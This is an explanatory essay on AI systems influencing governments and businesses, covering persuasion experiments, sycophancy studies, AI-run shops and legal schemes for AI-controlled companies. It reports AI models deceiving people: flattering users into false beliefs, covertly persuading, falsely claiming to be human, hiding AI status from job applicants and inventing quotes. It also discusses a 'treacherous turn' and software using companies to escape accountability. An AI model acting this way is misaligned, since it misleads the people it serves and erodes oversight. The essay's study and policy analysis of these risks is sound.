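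Robodebt's rule was so simple that a recipient with payslips and a calculator could show that it was wrong. The errors of a system that learns from data would be harder to demonstrate in court. But lawsuits, press coverage and advice that the government could no longer ignore did end Robodebt, and voters later elected the government that set up the inquiry. These are all forms of explicit control. Welfare recipients had little other leverage over the state because it did not depend on them for much tax revenue. Writers on gradual disempowerment expect more people to end up in this position.

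The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved software that was closer to modern AI. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and it often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake such as a missing signature. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The demands for full repayment were the harshest part of the scheme. They came from how officials and judges read the law, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. As in Australia, people set the objective and defended it, while software chose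 or charged more people than staff could have handled.

### AI against expert persuaders

In Australia, officials ignored early advice that was correct. Officials might also follow advice that is wrong or slanted, in which case an AI adviser's influence would depend on how persuasive it is.

The strongest evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

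| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No individual tested did reliably better than the AI average.

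The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Accuracy mattered much less. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. This is the most worrying result for government, because a minister may have only twenty minutes to read a long, confident briefing.

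Persuasion also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. For an official, though, a short-lived change of mind may be enough, because a signed contract stays in force even if the person who signed it later has second thoughts.

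### Covert persuasion in everyday use

The people in those experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for several weeks. For the next eight weeks, some had a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the normal assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

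The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the share of people who would vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change is not distinguishable from zero, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. A finer scale based on three questions did detect a very small effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. The mentions were also short, with a median length of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, and people who got more of them did not change their minds more. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

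A company determined to influence its users might have a larger effect than Velez and colleagues found, because they changed only the assistant's instructions, kept those instructions restrained and did not train the model to persuade. But they also picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so an attempt to shift votes in a major election might have a smaller effect.

### When the user wants to be told

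An assistant can also mislead people without trying to persuade them of anything in particular. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

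Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The example given is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when they don't really feel that way. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

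A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mostly measured the potential for such distortion. Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and for actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, which is probably an underestimate because people seldom come back to report it.

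Rates varied a lot by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software.

The AI most often distorted beliefs through flattery, by confirming what the user already thought. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models on user ratings may be rewarding this behavior.

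The study covers consumers and has no figures on officials at work. But flattery would matter in a department that wants a particular answer. In 2017 the Department of Social Services needed a lawyer to write that averaging was acceptable, and the royal commission found that the lawyer had been under pressure. A model that tends to agree with its user might write such an opinion without any pressure, and there would be no uneasy colleague who could later give evidence to an inquiry.

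### If many officials rely on one model

There is no known case of an AI system steering a government agency towards a goal of its own. The experiments show that AI can change the minds of ordinary people in text conversations, and that covert persuasion has only a weak effect when the topic rarely comes up. Any conclusion about officials has to be inferred from these results.

The main obstacle in the covert experiment would probably be smaller in a government office, because an official who uses an assistant to compare bids or draft a policy raises the relevant subject every time. These tasks also call for a recommendation, so a slanted one would not stand out as the remarks about basic income did. Officials may defer to the assistant for the same reasons as the reviewers of automated dismissals.

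Other differences would protect officials. They usually know more about their subject than a survey participant, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over people was somewhat smaller with well-informed participants (5.4 points against 7.0). Officials also hear from colleagues, lobbyists and opponents who disagree with the AI, though this helps less if the colleagues and lobbyists all consult the same model.

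A small slant in an AI model's recommendations can be hard for the office using it to notice. Suppose a ministry's officials decide 10,000 borderline grant applications a year and follow the model's recommendation 90% of the time. If a slant changes 2% of the recommendations, it changes 180 decisions. An auditor who reads 50 files at random would see, on average, about one of them, and that decision would look reasonable because the application was borderline. The pattern would appear only if someone compared thousands of decisions or gave the same files to a different model.

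The slant might not come from a goal the AI holds, and the ministry could not identify its source from the decisions alone. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Where governments already use AI

Governments now use AI at several stages of a decision. Britain's government has developed a tool called Consult, which sorts public responses to proposed policies into themes. The Scottish government first used it in 2025, on a consultation about cosmetic procedures with more than 2,000 responses, and officials checked the results. Such a tool saves a lot of reading, but it affects which complaints a minister hears about. Some leaders consult chatbots themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked them for a second opinion.

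Other systems recommend specific decisions. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had written an AI tool to find contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The AI model processed only the beginning of each contract and labeled those it classified as unnecessary "munchable". It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. The department said its staff reviewed the suggestions before cancelling any contracts.

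In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, began a trial in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments, and a clinician must review each refusal. But the companies earn a share of the savings, so the people and the software both operate under an incentive to refuse, much as Robodebt's officials worked under a savings target.

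Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, note that agencies increasingly use AI to produce, interpret and carry out policy, while the rules on delegating power and giving reasons still assume that a human official decides. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, agencies would have to explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

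### Albania's AI minister

Albania went furthest in the title it gave an AI system. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as the minister for public procurement. Rama promised it would rid government tenders of corruption, a long-standing problem in the country and an obstacle to joining the European Union.

Diella's actual powers were much more modest. It started in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so a person remained answerable for whatever it did. The government planned to transfer decisions on tenders to Diella step by step, but did not explain how people would supervise those decisions. The opposition called the appointment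 unconstitutional. In the first months after the appointment, there was no public sign that Diella had decided a tender by itself.

In October 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced 83 digital assistants, one for each member of parliament from the governing party, to follow debates and brief them. This would let a single system influence what most members of parliament hear, though it could only advise them and would have no formal power.

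In December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors had the head and a deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations are against the officials, not the software, but they show why replacing a procurement committee with an AI system may only move the opportunity for corruption. Someone who wanted to fix a tender could try to influence whoever writes the system's instructions instead of bribing a committee.

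## Shops run by AI agents, and whether an AI could control a company in law

Andon Labs, which made the simulated vending machines, set up a shop on Union Street in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to test whether an AI agent can run a real business. Both have lost money. The agent running the San Francisco shop has a company card and a staff, and it started with a budget of $100,000. It has no legally recognized title, and Andon Labs is the tenant and legal employer. Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI system could control a company with no person or firm behind it.

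### Project Vend

Andon Labs' first AI-run shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and took requests over the messaging service Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a short time it also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Claudius could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the part of its wholesalers without disclosing this to it.

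Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, reports that a second phase went better, with newer models and better tools eliminating most of the loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved Claudius's requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, which is a problem for any firm that plans to have one AI supervise another.

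Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the organizers had to step in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated their own machine into giving away all its stock. In Anthropic's offices, Claudius could not pay for anything without asking a person, which limited the damage.

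### Andon Market

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent far more resources, as The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes. The lab signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, $100,000, a payment card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras. The shop sells books, candles, prints and games, and customers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna.

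Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name from the shop's second week, adds a bank account, sales records and staff schedules to this list. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human approval, and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or a strategic question comes up. The post responds to skeptics, one of whom had asked for logs that separate the agent's decisions from people's. It describes the division but doesn't provide the logs.

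Luna advertised the jobs on the website Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science students who had no retail experience. It did not always mention that it was an AI unless an applicant asked, explaining that disclosure "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Withholding this was a sensible way to fill a vacancy, but it treated applicants poorly, since they might reasonably want to know what they would be working for. The ordinary goal of hiring for a shop gave the agent a reason not to disclose, without anyone giving it a hidden goal.

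Other decisions were simply bad. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, possibly because that country came first in a menu of locations. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. According to RetailWire, it also falsely claimed that the shop sold tea.

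The shop depends heavily on its agent, Luna. The Next Web reports that John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, visited to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take their money because nobody had authorized staff to accept payment. The sale took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

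Early on, Andon Market had sold about $2,000 of goods and spent about $15,000 on stock, plus rent of around $7,500 a month, according to Good Morning America. After five months, the shop's balance was $61,186, down $38,814, according to LobsterBlog, which drew on a report in TIME. Five months' rent alone would come to $37,500, and the shop also had to buy stock and pay at least two workers, so either sales improved a lot or Andon Labs pays some of the costs separately. The second seems more likely, since a September account of a visit, which Slashdot picked up from SFGate, has "No Customers" in its headline. If so, the shop's true loss is larger than the fall in its balance.

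### The café in Stockholm

Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026, starting with about $21,000. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) draws on Associated Press reporting and credits Mona with a competent start. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured permits for outdoor seating. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona sends them instructions over Slack. Mona also chose the staff by screening resumes and interviewing applicants by phone (Fortune, 2026).

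The daily running of the café went less well. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order for gloves drops out of that window, the agent can no longer take it into account when placing new orders.

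By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Some of that spending was on setup, so the later figures are a better test. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the AI model equal or exceed the café's revenue. If nine customers spend $6 each and the model costs $54 that day, nothing is left for coffee beans, wages or rent. A cheaper model would help a little, but no manager could sustain a café on nine customers a day.

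### How the August dismissal happened

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss a worker. Fuller accounts show that Luna had help firing the worker, but news outlets reported that an AI had fired a human employee. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reported the same.

Luna had written a staff handbook before it hired anyone. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's memory. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the policy called for a written warning after about four shifts. Over the following months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no step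 that affected the worker's contract. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems besides the employee's lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the shop.

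Eventually someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first recommended a formal warning. The person then told Luna that the employee had already received warnings, and after further prompting Luna agreed to dismissal, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation, so a person had to do it.

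In this case, people picked out the worker and the software approved their choice, which reverses the order in the Uber cases, where software picked out the drivers first. LobsterBlog claims, in a second-hand account, that Luna agreed only once the manager had made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. Even the wording that Andon Labs published was a leading question, and language models tend to agree with the people they talk to. A better test would have asked Luna the same question about a punctual employee, to see whether it recommended dismissal there too.

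Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same conclusion as Luna, and weaker ones hesitated more. If the replays included the lab's questions, they show how a model answers when asked about the subject, but not whether it would raise the subject itself.

Andon Labs has an interest in how this story is told. Its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Barmann sees little purpose in the shop beyond marketing. But the lab disclosed that Luna needed prompting, and this part of its account is probably reliable because it makes the story less impressive. The lab's co-founder Lukas Petersson also thought a human manager would have dismissed the employee much sooner. Luna then rushed to find a replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview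 and might not have been qualified.

### What people still did

The table shows who took the main steps in running the two businesses. All but the row on permits concern Andon Market.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Signing the lease and providing the money | Andon Labs |
| Choosing stock, prices and opening hours | Luna |
| Advertising jobs, interviewing and choosing staff | Luna |
| Employing the staff and guaranteeing their pay | Andon Labs |
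| Getting permits for the café's outdoor seating | Mona |
| Handling goods and looking after the shop | Hired staff |
| Raising the question of dismissal | Andon Labs |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna |
| Approving the dismissal and telling the worker | Andon Labs |

The lab employs the staff itself so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgment. Petersson said the lab would also overrule any illegal or unethical decision. An ordinary employer that used such an agent to save on managers would have less reason to provide either protection.

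The agents did control money and labor. Suppliers filled Luna's orders, and people applied for jobs, turned up (often late) and got paid. The shops confirm that an AI agent needs little more than an account, a phone line and someone willing to sign the lease to control money and labor. But the agents used their authority badly. An employee told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes other workers who found the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

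The goal in both shops belonged to an institution, Andon Labs, which told the agents to make a profit. Neither agent is known to have pursued a goal of its own. It is also unclear whether either could have, because it would have had to remember a hidden plan for months, and one of the agents lost its own staff handbook.

### What better models would change

Many of the failures came from poor memory, which will probably improve. An agent that kept track of its orders would not have bought 3,000 gloves for a few baristas, and one that remembered its handbook would have issued a written warning within weeks. In 2025, Anthropic expected better tools and models to fix many of Claudius's mistakes. It also noted that AI managers don't have to be perfect for firms to adopt them, as long as they do about as well as people at a lower cost.

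Firmer agents might also be less honest. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic left business skills and resistance to hostile agents out of one model's training because, according to Andon Labs, the business training had contributed to dishonest dealings. Its successor, Opus 5, earned more in the vending simulation and did not fall for scams, but it also invented quotes from competitors. The same training may help an agent refuse a customer who wants free stock and also teach it to mislead a supplier. Petersson worries that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can dismiss them.

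Better models would not bring customers to a shop that nobody needs. They would still need people to carry boxes, at least until robots can do it cheaply. Most importantly, a more capable Luna still could not sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name. If the store failed, Andon Labs would owe the rent for the rest of the three-year lease, because Luna has no assets and nobody can sue it. Luna nevertheless promises in its post that it will "own the outcomes" and that any failure of the store will be its own.

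### A company with no members

Andon Labs provided the shop's landlord with a tenant and its workers with an employer. A company can fill both roles without being a human being, so if an AI system could control a company, it might not need a firm like Andon Labs.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this was already possible in the United States, using a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a legal person, so it can own property and make contracts in its own name. Its owners, known as members, write an operating agreement that sets out how it makes decisions, and the law gives them a lot of freedom in what they write. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2015) describes how to use that freedom:

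1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person leaves the company, and nobody replaces them.

The LLC now has no members, but it still exists and its operating agreement still binds it. The program does not become a legal person, and it doesn't need to, because when it chooses to rent a server, the company is the customer.

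The weak point is the third step. Under a model law that many states have used, an LLC must close down after 90 days in a row without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement doesn't replace it. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), by another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, disputes this reading, and no well-known court ruling settles the question. A judge might well be reluctant to accept a company that is accountable to nobody.

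The dispute may matter less than it seems, because a founder who remained a member but never interfered would produce almost the same result, without any doubt about whether the company could exist. The boards in Critch's story similarly keep their legal powers but stop using them.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in business law, accepted Bayern's reasoning and found it alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because there they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A court can fine such a company or seize its property, but it cannot imprison anyone. Controlling a company would also let a program hide what it is, since a supplier who gets an order from an LLC rarely asks who decided to place it.

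LoPucki thought that governments would struggle to prevent this, for four reasons. Programs can control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. A company can quickly move its registration elsewhere. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registrations, which bring in fees, so a state that banned companies of this kind might lose them to another state.

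The third reason has become stronger in one respect. A 2021 US law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. But banks still usually ask who is behind a company before they open an account, and a criminal program would need someone to keep selling it computing power. It would also have to be good at business. In 2018 no program could have run a café, even badly, so the warning was about a distant future. The Stockholm café suggests that software can now do much of the work of running such a company, though the company would soon run out of money.

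### Companies as the identity of AI systems

Eight years after LoPucki's article, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) proposed deliberately putting AI systems in charge of companies. Their paper, *How to Count AIs*, starts from the problem of identifying which AI did something. In their example, a user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one was responsible.

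Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity means connecting each action to a human who should answer for it. "Thick" identity means picking out the AI itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that the law can reward or punish it. They think thick identity is necessary because people can't supervise everything their agents do. An AI that gains from harmful behavior may not tell its user about it, so punishing the user won't always prevent the harm.

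Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an LLC, it would be a legal person. Unlike Bayern's memberless company, it would have to be owned by identifiable people, but AI systems would run it. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AIs. An action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the certificate. This would handle thin identity, because every certified action could be traced to an owner.

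Thick identity is supposed to develop through self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. Its manager would therefore share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail, so each surviving A-corp would tend to behave like a single agent that wants to keep its assets. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid having to pay damages even if it didn't care about the law.

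How well this works depends on how much the company has to lose. Suppose a shortcut would earn an A-corp $50,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. If the company has $2 million, its expected loss is $100,000, so the shortcut isn't worth it. If it has only $300,000, a court can take no more than that, so the expected loss is $30,000 and the shortcut pays. Human-owned companies create the same problem, and the usual answers are compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital. There is a little evidence that AI agents would respond to penalties. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down cartels mainly because of the possible consequences.

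### Objections to the A-corp

Arbel and colleagues say their reasons for the proposal are practical and don't depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They argue that penalties are useful if a system plans ahead and the penalties change what it does. This is their reply to the possible objection that the proposal treats software as a person.

A harder case is an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, a change that alignment researchers call a "treacherous turn". Fines deter a company only if it expects to remain within the reach of courts, and such an AI might not. In the meantime, an A-corp would give the AI a lawful way to accumulate assets, although these would at least be on record.

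Arbel and colleagues also address the objection that A-corps could lead to an AI oligarchy or to gradual disempowerment. The main protection in their design is that people must own every A-corp, so any wealth the AIs accumulate would legally belong to people. This answers the fear that AI systems would end up owning the economy. The owners could also be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

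It is a weaker answer to the fear that people would lose control of it. Kulveit's example of the British monarch and tax revenue applies here. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect that an A-corp's goals will generally match those of its AI managers. They also rely on competition to eliminate companies that waste resources, and a manager could see paying the owners as waste. Critch feared the same kind of selection in the production web. Owners would need a practical way to dismiss an AI manager and take the money out, and they would have to be willing to do so while the company was doing well.

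### Laws that deny AI personhood

Arbel and colleagues' plan would need new legislation. As they note, Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires corporate directors to be human. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but the EU has not created one.

Several American states have instead ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies and courts from recognizing AI as a legal person in 2024. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported.

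These state laws would probably not stop the arrangement Bayern described, because the company is the legal person and the program only directs its actions. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, addresses control more directly. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property and prevent them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A company could still comply by appointing a human director who approves whatever its AI recommends.

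## What oversight of AI acting through institutions would require

Even a human director who checked everything an AI recommended could miss a problem that appears only when many companies use the same software.

Suppose twenty companies of equal size buy packaging, and each places 5% of its orders with the same supplier. All twenty use purchasing software that runs on the same AI model. After an update, the model favors that supplier, and each company moves another 10% of its orders there. Managers only have to review shifts of 15% or more, so no manager reviews the change. The supplier's share of the market rises from 5% to 15%.

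A lower threshold would help less than it seems. With a threshold of 8%, twenty managers would each review one modest change, and the software could probably give a good reason for it, such as a lower price. The change stands out only when someone adds up all the orders. Suppose the supplier's share of each company's orders normally varies by about four percentage points a month, independently of the other companies. A rise of ten points is then two and a half times the usual variation for one company. The supplier's share of the whole market normally varies by only 0.9 points (4 divided by the square root of 20), so the same rise is about eleven times the usual variation for the market.

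Agents can also crowd onto one resource when their information is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two simulated servers before a deadline. In one test, nine agents each had a job left to finish, and the larger server had room for six jobs and the smaller for two. The agents saw an accurate record that the larger server, which had been down, was working again. In all 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose that server, so they finished six jobs instead of eight and left the smaller server idle. All five models in the study left some capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number, without explaining its purpose, spread the jobs more evenly in two of the models.

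*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It distinguishes three kinds of failure in groups of agents. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude, as the vending machine agents did. The twenty buyers don't fit neatly into any of these because their agents never deal with each other, so an overseer who looked only for collusion would find nothing wrong with them. The paper covers such cases under risk factors, which include similar systems that fail together and feedback loops between systems that react to each other.

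### Knowing which agents act, and for whom

Anyone investigating the supplier's rise would first have to discover that all twenty companies use the same model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ID for each running copy of an agent. Like a license plate, the ID could be traced to a person or company, though perhaps only by authorized parties. It could also carry certificates, such as one stating that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. If it also named the underlying model, an investigator could quickly see that the twenty companies' agents share one. IDs could also link an agent to the copies it creates to do parts of a task.

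The system works only if other parties recognize the IDs and ask for them. It also reduces users' anonymity, which could discourage whistleblowers, and a leak could show criminals which agents are worth attacking. Certificates may also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Research from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one.

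One objection is that criminals won't register their agents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent after it has acted, without universal registration. Investigators put distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for that text. In tests on real agents, simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid detection, and subtler ones still worked when an adversary paraphrased the text. The method needs the provider's help, however, and an agent that runs on its owner's computer may leave no records with any provider.

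Arbel and colleagues propose identifying AI agents through the companies the agents run. They argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and compare the task to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities.

### Records that cross company boundaries

Each of the twenty companies can see only its own record of orders. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shared ledger of what agents do and decide. Each entry would contain a code computed from the entry before it, so if someone altered an old entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back through several companies' agents to the decision that started it, much as the audit trail for US shares lets them follow an order across exchanges.

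Companies would have good reasons to object. The ledger would contain their prices and suppliers, and pooled data can itself weaken competition, as the Justice Department alleged in the RealPage case. A regulator could hold the data instead of the companies, or collect much less of it. If each of the twenty companies reported only how much it bought from each supplier every month, the regulator could see the packaging supplier's rise by adding up twenty numbers each month. It would then know which supplier to investigate, though not which agent placed an order or why.

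A tamper-proof ledger can't show that an entry was true when it was made, but reports from outsiders would help. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could report incidents involving other agents, including agents that run on private computers where no provider can monitor them. Agents can also write convincing false reports, so recipients would need a way to filter them. Companies may hesitate to report their own failures, but Chan and colleagues note that confidential reporting has reduced this reluctance in aviation.

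### Measuring joint results and human influence

To measure the combined effect of a model's decisions across companies, a regulator could compare companies that use the model with companies that don't. If one supplier's share of packaging orders rose to 15% among companies using the model and stayed at 5% among the others, the model would be a likely cause. The regulator can't make this comparison once every company uses the same model.

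Kulveit and colleagues want to measure more broadly how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. They would also track the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural measures include how much of the most widely consumed content people still create. For politics, they would track AI's role in lobbying and the complexity of new laws, which is a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them.

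All of these measures are proxies. A company could reduce the number of decisions "made mainly by AI" by having a manager click "OK" on each one. To test for this, an auditor could mix 100 bad recommendations into 10,000 ordinary ones. If the managers caught only five, the software would effectively be making the decisions. Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes difficult to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question.

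Measurement is one of four kinds of remedy they discuss. A second is to limit AI's influence directly, for example by restricting what it may own or by taxing the revenue it generates to support human work. A third is to strengthen people's influence, through faster democratic processes or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. The last is research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could stay aligned with human interests. They say nobody yet has a convincing plan for this.

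### The power to slow down or stop

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that act in stages. If some agents suddenly trade much more often, or one group takes over most of a resource, the market would first raise the fees they pay or limit how many requests they can make. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential agent activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had worked out what was wrong.

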